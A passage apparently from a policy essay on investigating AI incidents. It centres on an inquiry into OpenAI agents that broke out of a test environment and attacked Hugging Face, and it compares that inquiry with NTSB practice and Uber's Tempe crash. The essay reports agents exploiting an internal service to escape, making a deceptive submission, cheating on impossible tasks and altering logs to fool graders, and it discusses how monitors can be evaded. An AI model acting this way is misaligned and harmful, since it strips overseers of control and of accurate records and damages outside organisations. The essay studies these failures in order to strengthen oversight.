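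The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI initially accepted because assembling everything would take much longer. OpenAI later gathered a larger collection and invited them back. For the third visit, it selected transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimated covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

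The extra evidence changed the investigators' findings. They discovered the falsified entries, which affected some 7% of the transcripts, only during the last visit. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the whole incident "shifted greatly" once it had the more complete data. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the second visit, the investigators could have published an honest report that clearly stated its limits but missed one of the most important findings.

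OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to supply data, but that was the company's choice, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. That model had been withdrawn, and even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it.

#### Reliance on a model involved in the attack

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

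The investigators tried to check the model's work by hand but often had to defer to its account. They found no specific case of it lying, but they could not rule it out. A subtler problem is that the model accepted the agents' reasoning too readily, which can make an account misleading even if no single statement is false. For example, it described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious.

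Investigators could not have completed an inquiry of this size in six days without AI. With more time, they could have checked more of the analysis by hand. Separately, they could have cross-checked it with a model from another developer, as the US agencies now recommend. Both checks would still have relied on incomplete evidence.

#### Control of the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could delete any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to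 their conclusions.

The company also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They sent it several drafts between 1 and 21 August. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before the two reports came out on the same day.

These terms improved on those of an earlier review, in which METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. A right to delete secrets is narrower than a right to approve the whole text, and a public statement about redactions lets readers know when something important is missing.

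In a footnote, the investigators say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, but also want to avoid punishing companies that voluntarily share damaging information. Readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without this concern. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows that a company can influence a report without asking for changes.

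| Part of independence | NTSB | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Congress | No fee; OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of model use |
| Scope | The board, within its legal mandate | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates |
| Access | The board can compel evidence | OpenAI supplied records and met requests voluntarily |
| Text | The board, within legal limits on disclosure | Investigators wrote it; OpenAI could delete non-public information |
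| Publication | The board | By agreement, on the same day as OpenAI's report |

### Criticism and replies

Jackson and Ford praise the investigators and credit OpenAI for inviting them. But they object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", despite its personal, institutional and financial interests in the result. They point to the short visits, the restricted dates and the lack of access to the main model. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI analysis.

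Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports a harsher accusation from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. In a letter on 9 September, he accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. This appears to contradict the investigators' statement about redactions, but both could be right. The investigators considered what mattered to seven narrow questions, while a Senate committee may care more about who knew what in June.

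The investigators reply that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered questions during a busy period and provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. Most of the facts that critics have used against the inquiry appear in the investigators' own limitations section, so the dispute is more about whether future inquiries should work the same way than about what happened. Cotra has addressed this publicly and, according to Jackson and Ford, does not think the public should have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data.

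OpenAI has given specific reasons for the inquiry's dates and says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents that arise in training and testing. Business Standard also quotes OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calling for mandatory national regulation. The company wants that regulation to include independent assessments and incident reporting. But an independent assessment of a model before release would not by itself give anyone the power to investigate the company after an accident, and it could leave unchanged who chooses the investigator.

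### The argument for compulsory investigation

The case for giving an outside body legal power to investigate rests on five premises:

1. Some AI incidents reveal dangers that people outside the company need to understand.
2. The company holds most of the evidence and has reasons to limit what others learn.
3. An inquiry that needs the company's consent cannot reliably overcome this.
4. Courts, prosecutors and legislators are not a good substitute.
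5. A specialist public body could do better at an acceptable cost.

If all five are true, governments should require independent investigations of the most serious incidents.

The easiest premise to support is that outsiders need to understand these dangers, because one company's disclosure can help another find failures it had missed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. Victims also need information to decide which systems to repair and whom to warn.

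OpenAI also has a clear conflict of interest, although that doesn't prove it hid anything. Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide how they disclose incidents and what reaches outside researchers and officials. OpenAI released far more about this breach than California law required, since the state had judged it to be below its reporting threshold. But the public has to trust that what the company withheld was less important.

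The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, reviewed major cyberattacks but had no power to subpoena evidence, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. Its 2024 report nevertheless found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to its email service, and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board could be this critical because Microsoft did not control the text, which suggests that an inquiry needing an AI company's consent need not produce a gentle report. However, Microsoft was a large government supplier with strong reasons to cooperate, and a board without subpoena power depends on such reasons. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

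Other institutions can already compel evidence. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Hawley opened a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Business Standard adds that the senator asked 16 detailed questions and demanded records by 1 October. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than the public knew.

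These efforts suggest that prosecutors and senators can investigate OpenAI. But a prosecutor mainly looks for breaches of the law, and a senator may want a dramatic hearing. Neither normally has staff who can rerun an agent's task or trace a behaviour through a model's training. A company facing a lawsuit will also route its answers through lawyers. Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts and examine OpenAI's conduct. LawAI, their institute, quotes Arnold's conclusion that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". The Hugging Face case supports this for incidents of similar complexity, but it doesn't show that every minor incident, such as an agent submitting an unwanted web form, needs a federal inquiry.

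The last premise, that a public body could do better at an acceptable cost, depends on how it would handle three objections.

#### Trade secrets

A full investigation of an AI agent may require access to its weights, training data and training methods. Leaking this material could help competitors or hostile governments, and the damage would be hard to undo. OpenAI's redactions show that even basic facts about an incident can include information the company considers valuable.

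The NTSB has a milder version of this problem. It can read material that it may not publish, and federal law restricts its release of trade secrets. Legal protection doesn't prevent accidental disclosure, though. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reports that the board had to withdraw public documents from thousands of investigations in 2026. Recent AI tools had allowed people to reconstruct cockpit audio from published images, although the law forbids the board from releasing such recordings.

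Someone investigating an AI incident could reduce the risk of leaking secrets by working on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did, and leaving the model weights there. The company could mark passages it considers secret, but the investigator would decide whether to remove them and would tell the public what kind of information was missing. A court or a cleared expert could settle disputes. This would still expose secrets to more people than a voluntary inquiry does. That seems acceptable for a serious incident, but investigating dozens of minor cases would increase the risk without teaching investigators much more.

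#### Scarce experts

Few people understand frontier agents well enough to investigate them, and AI companies can pay them much more than a government can. Many of them have worked at these companies, own shares in them, or have friends there. If an inquiry excluded everyone with such ties, its staff might not understand the evidence.

A new investigative body might not need many investigators. If it chose ten incidents a year and assigned five people to each for four months, it would need 200 person-months a year, or about 17 full-time investigators. By comparison, the NTSB has around 400 employees. The new body could also hire METR and similar groups for particular cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, without giving the company under investigation a say in which groups it hires.

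The party system offers another source of experts. In the Hugging Face case, the parties could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and suppliers whose software the agents had exploited. OpenAI's engineers would explain their systems, and Hugging Face's engineers would check that account against their own logs. Including a victim would help to offset the developer's advantage in knowledge. The investigator would still have to write the analysis, because the parties might all prefer to blame someone outside the investigation.

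#### Weaker motives to disclose

Compulsory investigation could make companies less willing to look for incidents or report them to the authorities. Investigators would no longer need an invitation, so they would not have to worry about losing future ones, but a similar problem would arise before the investigation, when the company decides what to search for and what to disclose.

The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because an airline can't hide a crashed aircraft, whereas an AI developer may be the only party that knows its agent entered another organisation's systems. Suppose an investigation costs the company $20 million in staff time and lost business, and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Reporting costs $20 million. Staying silent carries a 10% chance of paying for both the investigation and a penalty, so the penalty must exceed $180 million for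 silence to cost more on average. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Reputation, conscience and the risk of whistleblowing also influence companies, but a small fine adds little to these pressures.

A government could improve these odds by penalizing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, letting reports from victims and staff trigger an investigation, and requiring companies to keep logs that outsiders can audit. Limits on the use of the investigators' report in court, like those on NTSB reports, would also reduce the legal risk for a company that reports promptly.

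A high, predictable trigger for investigations would also help. Arnold and Llerena propose opening investigations only when clear criteria are met and limiting them to the incident. One possible rule would require an inquiry when an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems and the operator fails to stop it within a day. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. A company that stopped its agent within minutes would only have to file a report and perhaps answer a few questions, so companies would still have an incentive to monitor their agents well.

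An acceptable design would also have to be fast. OpenAI and the outside team published 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while an NTSB inquiry into a major crash can take longer than the commercial life of an AI model. Investigators could publish a preliminary factual report within a month, so that other developers could act on it, and then study the causes more slowly. On balance, the Hugging Face case is a good argument for a small body with strong powers and a narrow mandate. The main uncertainty is whether that body would hear about enough incidents.

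### Proposals for an investigating body

In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member body that could subpoena evidence but not regulate. It would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would run a voluntary system for anonymised near-miss reports. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them.

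Such a board would take control of evidence and publication away from the developer. The president would still appoint its members and might be able to remove them. To resemble the NTSB more closely, the board would also need rules for company experts and for the use of its reports in court.

Its scope may be too narrow to cover the Hugging Face incident, which inspired much of this debate. SC Media describes reviews of agents' attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Many companies use Hugging Face, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the incident might not qualify under that description. ExecutiveGov describes a broader mandate that also covers other systems, with particular attention to critical infrastructure.

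*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further bipartisan proposal from November. Under a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official could license independent organisations to assess developers' practices and their responses to detected risks, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could restrict development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licence can establish that an assessor is competent, but the assessor's independence would still depend on who chooses and pays it. The same department would oversee the licensing system and have the power to restrict developers, whereas the NTSB is separate from the regulator.

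Congress has passed none of these bills, and any still pending in early January 2027 will lapse. They also focus on cyberattacks and frontier developers, so they would probably not cover a hospital where an AI assistant had given a patient the wrong dose.

StateScoop describes a framework, based partly on aviation, in which state officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate direct harm from generative AI. Developers would bring necessary knowledge, but the state would have to exclude them from the final analysis to match the NTSB's independence.

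The Health Services Safety Investigations Body has investigated patient safety in England since 2023. It can compel evidence, does not assign blame and generally keeps what witnesses tell it confidential. It could examine why nurses across many hospitals had stopped reading an AI system's drafts, but it takes on too few cases to investigate every wrong dose. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services. The investigator would then be part of an organisation whose inspections it might need to criticise.

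## Turning findings into revised requirements

After investigators establish what happened and why, the system stays the same until someone with authority over it changes its requirements. This step begins with a finding, which identifies a design assumption and presents evidence from the system's use that the assumption is false. It ends with a revised requirement, which states what must now be true, who is responsible for making it true, and how someone will check.

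### Instance, class and assumption

In the hospital case, the IT department could repair the instance by restarting the software that copies prescriptions to the medication list, which would make the list current again. A rule that blocks any discharge sheet whose doses differ from the current prescription repairs the class, because it catches outdated doses whatever the cause. Both repairs leave the software company assuming that a nurse reads each draft. If the assistant omits the warning sign that should bring a patient back to hospital, the only safeguard is a nurse who approves drafts without reading them. To change the assumption, the company must either design the assistant as though nobody reads the drafts, or change the nurses' work so that they do read them, and then measure whether they do. OpenAI changed an assumption after the GPT-4o update when it stopped treating good test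 scores as enough for a launch.

It is often right to repair the instance first, since that may take minutes and patients are going home that evening, but it is a mistake to close the case once the repair is done.

Telling the nurses to check the drafts more carefully doesn't set a requirement, because nobody can tell whether a nurse has met it. The instruction doesn't specify what to compare with what, or what share of errors a nurse must catch. It also keeps the false assumption, so after the next wrong dose the hospital can conclude only that somebody was careless. A developer's promise to monitor its agents more closely has the same problems. A requirement would specify which runs the monitor covers, how soon a person must see an alert, what that person must then do, and how many planted violations the monitor must catch.

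Older safety fields have good examples of the difference. In May 2025, a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the bumping post. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the operator reminded its employees to stay focused and vigilant. It also cut the speed limit for approaching end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 mph, at which a vehicle has a ninth of the kinetic energy, and installed devices that trigger the emergency brake if a train overshoots. An inspector can measure train speeds and test the devices, but can't check whether employees stay vigilant.

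Sometimes the best revision removes the need for a judgement. In 2022, a seaplane crashed off Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Part of its tail control had unscrewed in flight because a lock ring was missing. The manufacturer's manual had relied on mechanics to decide whether a used ring was still fit to fly. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes the revised manual, which calls for a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part.

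### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own sensors and self-driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why neither the software nor the operator braked in time.

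| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and then expects her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay |
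| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber's software was not designed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's past movement, and it discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane. Uber had plenty of evidence that people cross this way. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course for operators used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation.

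Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for harder braking than they allowed, the software held back braking for a second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. The car covered about 19 metres in that time, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software still did not brake hard to soften the impact.

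Such a delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and prevent the crash. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when a new tablet simplified the second person's note-taking and the company gave both jobs to one operator. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at watching for failures in automation, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's assumption that the operator was watching would therefore have become less true as its software improved.

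Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the two systems' radars.

The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had already banned phone use, though someone who read only the probable cause might think operators needed a sterner warning about it.

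The table matches the main findings to the board's six recommendations and to what changed. NHTSA is the US road safety regulator. A safety management system is a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks.

| Finding | Recommendation | What changed | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks and lost their history when it reclassified them | Uber: complete a safety management system | The software can predict a crossing anywhere and keeps earlier positions | The assumption about pedestrians, and a class of tracking failures |
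| The software delayed braking and would not brake hard to soften a crash | The same | Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a crash | The assumption that an operator will act in time |
| Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking | The same | It now stays on during tests | A class: whatever Uber's software misses and Volvo's can detect |
| Uber relied on one operator and rarely checked the video | NHTSA and Arizona: assess developers' plans for inattentive operators | Two operators, and a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor | The assumption of attention, which Uber now measures |
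| Uber had no safety department or safety plan | Uber: complete a safety management system | A separate safety department; any employee can ask for testing to stop | How Uber looks for its next false assumption |
| No authority evaluated plans for road tests | NHTSA: make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them. Arizona: have experts review applications. Association of state vehicle agencies: urge other states to do so | NHTSA declined | Nothing at federal level |

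Only one of the six recommendations went to Uber. It asked for a safety management system and did not mention crosswalks or braking. Uber had restarted testing in December 2018, 11 months before the board adopted its report, with most of the technical changes already in place. The broader recommendation made sense because the crosswalk assumption was one of several that nobody at the company had the job of questioning.

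Outsiders checked only some of these changes. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time, but nobody outside Uber repeated that test. Volvo ran its own simulations, and the British organisation Thatcham Research staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Those tests covered only the Volvo's built-in braking, which either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

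Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased unnecessary hard braking. But the company was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas its cars had previously driven at up to 45 mph, so this doesn't show that false alarms would have stayed rare on the old routes.

The city of Tempe also made a repair. The central reservation beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and the city replaced the path with rocks. This makes the road harder to cross, but only at that spot.

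### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 lasted less than two days. Engineers found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they rebuilt it, withdrew the login the agents had shared, and blocked the routes they had used. OpenAI says the service was rebuilt early on 6 July. Agents tried and failed to reach the internet three times later that day, but just after midnight on 8 July they got out through the same service by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw. The engineers had fixed specific weaknesses without changing the assumption that this service could safely separate the agents from the internet.

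The plan that the company published in August goes much further.

| Finding | Announced change | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| One compromised service gave agents a way out | Several independent layers of isolation, designed on the basis that any single part may fail | The assumption that one barrier will hold |
| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | Wider automatic monitoring, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes; a pause if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 | A class of missed warnings, and the assumption that a run may continue until someone proves it dangerous |
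| Training had rewarded cheating and probing of the surroundings | More scoring against unsafe behaviour, and thresholds for intervening in a training run | A class of behaviour |
| The agents' conduct did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident | Triggers for escalation, named teams, and clear authority to stop a run | The assumption that existing procedures would recognise the problem |

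The rule about pausing may be the most important of these. It would have required the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June to show conclusively that the alert was false. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA's engineers had the opposite burden of proving that there was a danger.

The changes match the findings least well on impossible tasks. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some training tasks were also broken. In May, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open tried to break out through the internal service to fetch them. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but admits that it can't ensure that every one can be solved as intended.

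The August plan's list of training changes doesn't mention impossible tasks specifically, although its general measures against cheating should help. A requirement aimed at the assumption might read: "An agent that reports it can't complete a task within its permissions must score higher than one that exceeds them to complete it." The company could check this by planting tasks it knows are impossible in every training run and tallying the agents' responses and the scores they receive.

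Much of the plan describes what the company intends to do. The 30-minute notification is a goal, as is monitoring every run in which a model can use tools. The company is still developing software to halt tests across the organisation. The plan sets no minimum share of violations that the monitors must catch.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify improvements, and its own safety bodies reviewed the work. But OpenAI names no outside organisation that has tested the finished controls, and the terms of METR and Redwood's inquiry excluded the remedies. The company's own evidence includes a new test, built from the incident, of how often models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is reassuring about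 OpenAI's products but less relevant to the research runs where the incident happened, because the company deliberately removes some of those safeguards in such runs to measure what a model can do.

### Rewriting the hospital's requirement

Suppose the software company finds from its logs that nurses approve drafts in a median of four seconds. A nurse reading 240 words a minute can read 16 words in that time and would need 100 seconds to read a 400-word sheet. So at least half the approvals involved no careful reading, unless nurses had already read the drafts on another screen, which the company should check first.

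| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The software sends no sheet until a nurse has approved it | The software also compares every medicine and dose with the hospital's main prescription system. It blocks any sheet that differs, or that it can't compare, until a pharmacist or the prescribing doctor resolves the problem |
| Assumption | The nurse reads the draft | The main system holds the current prescription |
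| Who makes it hold | The nurse | The software company builds the comparison; the hospital keeps the connection working and has someone available to resolve blocks |
| Test | Does every sheet have an approval? | Does the software block drafts with planted errors, even when the approver accepts everything after four seconds? |

The comparison must use the main system because the copied list had gone out of date. The requirement names a doctor as well as a pharmacist because no pharmacist was on duty on the evening of the incident.

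False alarms could make the new requirement ineffective, and fear of them had already led Uber to delay its braking. If the software wrongly blocked 5% of sheets at a hospital with 200 discharges a day, staff would have to clear ten of these blocks a day and might begin overriding them in four seconds too. The requirement therefore needs a second limit, on false alarms, such as blocking no more than 1 in 100 correct sheets.

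The new requirement also assumes that the dose in the main system is correct. If a doctor writes a lower dose in a note but forgets to change the prescription, the sheet and the main system will agree on the wrong dose. The company should record this assumption so that the next investigator can check it. The comparison also does not cover the warning signs. Ordinary software could insert hospital-approved text for each condition, so that safety no longer depends on a nurse noticing an omission.

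### How many clean trials are enough

The company can test the comparison on drafts with planted wrong doses, using a copy of the system that no patient depends on. Suppose the software misses each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

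If the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss in n trials. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 wrong doses, the company therefore needs about 6,000 trials without a miss. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company needs roughly 9,500 trials in total. It can't discard the miss and start counting again unless it has changed the software.

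The trials must also resemble real use. If the 6,000 drafts came from 60 patient files, each repeated 100 times, the company would learn little from them about other patients. In the worst case, every repeat of a file gives the same result, and the bound on the share of files that cause a miss is 3/60, or 5%. The test set should include medicines with similar names, doses in different units, and prescriptions that a doctor changes while the nurse has the draft open.

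Checking the result on the wards takes longer. Showing that the rate of wrong doses has fallen below the earlier example's 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 clean discharges, or 75 days at one hospital. Showing a tenfold improvement takes 150,000 discharges, or more than two years. Forty hospitals of the same size could show that improvement in 19 days by pooling their records. A discharge counts as clean only if someone has compared the sheet with the right prescription, because a patient who took a wrong dose without obvious harm may never report it.

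If the company replaces the language model, evidence about the old model's error rate no longer applies. The comparison is ordinary software, so most evidence about it remains useful. This is a good reason to put a safeguard outside the model where possible.

### Replays and permanent tests

Operators that follow the US agencies' advice to replay an incident can start by giving the recorded transcript to a new monitor and checking whether it raises an alarm. OpenAI did this with the reviewing model from its coding product, and in preliminary experiments the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. But a recording can only test whether a monitor detects what the agents did last time. An agent that meets a new barrier may look for a way around it, as the agents did after the July repair, so engineers also need to rerun the task live, in an environment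 without real outside connections, to see how the agent responds.

A company can turn the incident into a permanent test that every later version must pass. The hospital's supplier would keep the outdated list and the doctor's note, remove the patient's identity, and run the case hundreds of times whenever it changed the model, the standing instructions or the template. Engineers would also vary the medicine, the wording of the note and the age of the list to test for similar failures. Permanent tests matter because old faults return. OpenAI warns that security gaps often reopen by accident, through human error or a combination of small changes, and plans to have its own models test its research systems regularly.

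A permanent test becomes less informative once the developer trains a model on it. Suppose the developer of the hospital's language model trains it on 500 versions of the wrong-dose case until it makes no mistakes. The model may have learned to prefer the latest prescription or to recognise the format of the test files. To find out, the supplier could ask clinicians who haven't seen the training cases to write new ones. If the model made no errors in 3,000 familiar cases but 12 in 3,000 new ones, the 0.4% error rate on the new cases would better predict its behaviour on a ward. The supplier should keep the new cases out of training and replace them if they leak.

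Training may also teach a model to hide what it does. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack, it found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to keep automatic graders from detecting cheating. The attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received, and the models described the deception openly in their written reasoning. A developer that penalises models for what they write in their reasoning may lose that openness.

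A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor whose verdicts never influence training. The developer should also compare the monitor's alerts with an independent count of rule violations. If agents break the rules as often as before on a set of trap tasks, but the monitor raises half as many alerts, the monitor has become less effective, and the agents may have learned to evade it.

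### Tracking recommendations to closure

Even a sound recommendation can change nothing, so the National Transportation Safety Board tracks each one until it is closed, which usually takes several years. The board rates the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable while a recommendation is open, and gives a similar rating when it closes one. In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations. It counted 67 closures that year as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so 88% of these closures were acceptable. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives a long-run success rate of almost 82%.

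These figures overstate the board's influence, because a refused recommendation can stay open for years without counting as a failure. After the Tempe crash, the board asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars and to evaluate those reports. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It asked the board to rate this response as acceptable. The lack of agreed criteria was a reasonable concern, but waiting for developers to agree lets the companies NHTSA regulates decide when regulation begins. NTSB (2023) rated the response to both recommendations unacceptable, and NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still shows no closing date for either.

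The results of safety recommendations also vary by recipient. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA, the aviation regulator. In nearly a quarter of cases, the board either closed the recommendation with the FAA's response judged unacceptable or replaced it after a later crash.

An acceptable closure shows that the recipient did what the NTSB asked, which may be very little. The NTSB asked the association of state vehicle agencies to tell states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to review test plans. It closed that recommendation as acceptable in December 2020, yet it notes that many states still don't require such reviews. The recommendation to Uber closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB also closes recommendations that events have overtaken,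 for example when a company goes out of business, so a closure doesn't always mean that anyone finished the work.

The board can at least make a refusal public. *Title 49 Transportation* of the U.S. Code requires it to send Congress an annual list of the recommendations to the transportation secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with any explanations from either side. In July 2026, six months after the board issued 50 recommendations on the collision that killed 67 people near Washington, its chairwoman publicly pressed for action on those still open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

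The AI reporting laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require developers to publish whether they have completed their corrective actions. A public register could show this without revealing how any control works. For each change, it would list the finding behind it, the person responsible, the due date, the test, and who outside the company had seen the result. OpenAI's August plan would be a good first entry because it mixes finished controls with work in progress and gives no completion dates.

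## How organisations suppress or filter reports

A public register of corrective actions can include only problems that someone in charge has heard about. In the hospital case, suppose a nurse writes to the ward manager, "On evening shifts we approve the drafts without reading them." The manager tells the IT department that staff find it hard to check drafts at busy times. The IT department asks the software company for a faster approval screen. Each person shortened the message honestly and sensibly, but the company may now make it easier to approve a draft unread.

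### Suppression, filtering and disagreement

The nurse's warning was filtered, meaning that it weakened on its way to the software company although nobody intended this. It would have been suppressed if someone had decided to stop it, for example if the ward manager had deleted the message because the hospital was about to renew its contract. The nurse could not distinguish either case from a third, in which the company received the full message, found from its logs that nurses read the drafts on another screen, and reasonably decided to change nothing.

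| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | An instruction to delete, delay or leave out something; different accounts for different audiences | The full report reached everyone entitled to it |
| Filtering | Each version is weaker than the last, and the original surprises people at the top | Someone who knew the original asked for a weaker version |
| Honest disagreement | The person deciding read the full report, recorded reasons and said what evidence would change the decision | Refusal to run a cheap test that could settle the question |

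An investigator needs the drafts and forwarded messages as well as the final report. Even these may not show whether a report was suppressed or filtered, because people who want to stop a report seldom write down why. A manager who tells staff to raise problems only by phone ensures that few reports leave a record, even without stopping any particular one. If the manager expected bad news, this is closer to suppression than to filtering.

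### Blaming the user

After the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, American submarine crews reported that their Mark 14 torpedoes passed under ships, exploded early or hit without exploding. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, mostly blamed poor aim and maintenance. This was plausible at first, since crews were new to combat and often missed. But the bureau had little evidence of its own. Before the war, the Navy had tried the magnetic exploder on a real target only twice, in 1926, and it had worked once.

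In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet deeper than set. The bureau criticised Lockwood's method, then ran its own tests and in August conceded that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. Once they ran at the right depth, the faults in the magnetic exploder became easier to see, and the Pacific Fleet ordered crews to switch it off in June 1943. Crews then relied on the contact exploder, which also failed. Lockwood's staff, by then in Hawaii, dropped dummy warheads from 90 feet, and the exploder failed in seven of ten head-on impacts. Submarines began to carry repaired torpedoes almost 22 months after the country entered the war.

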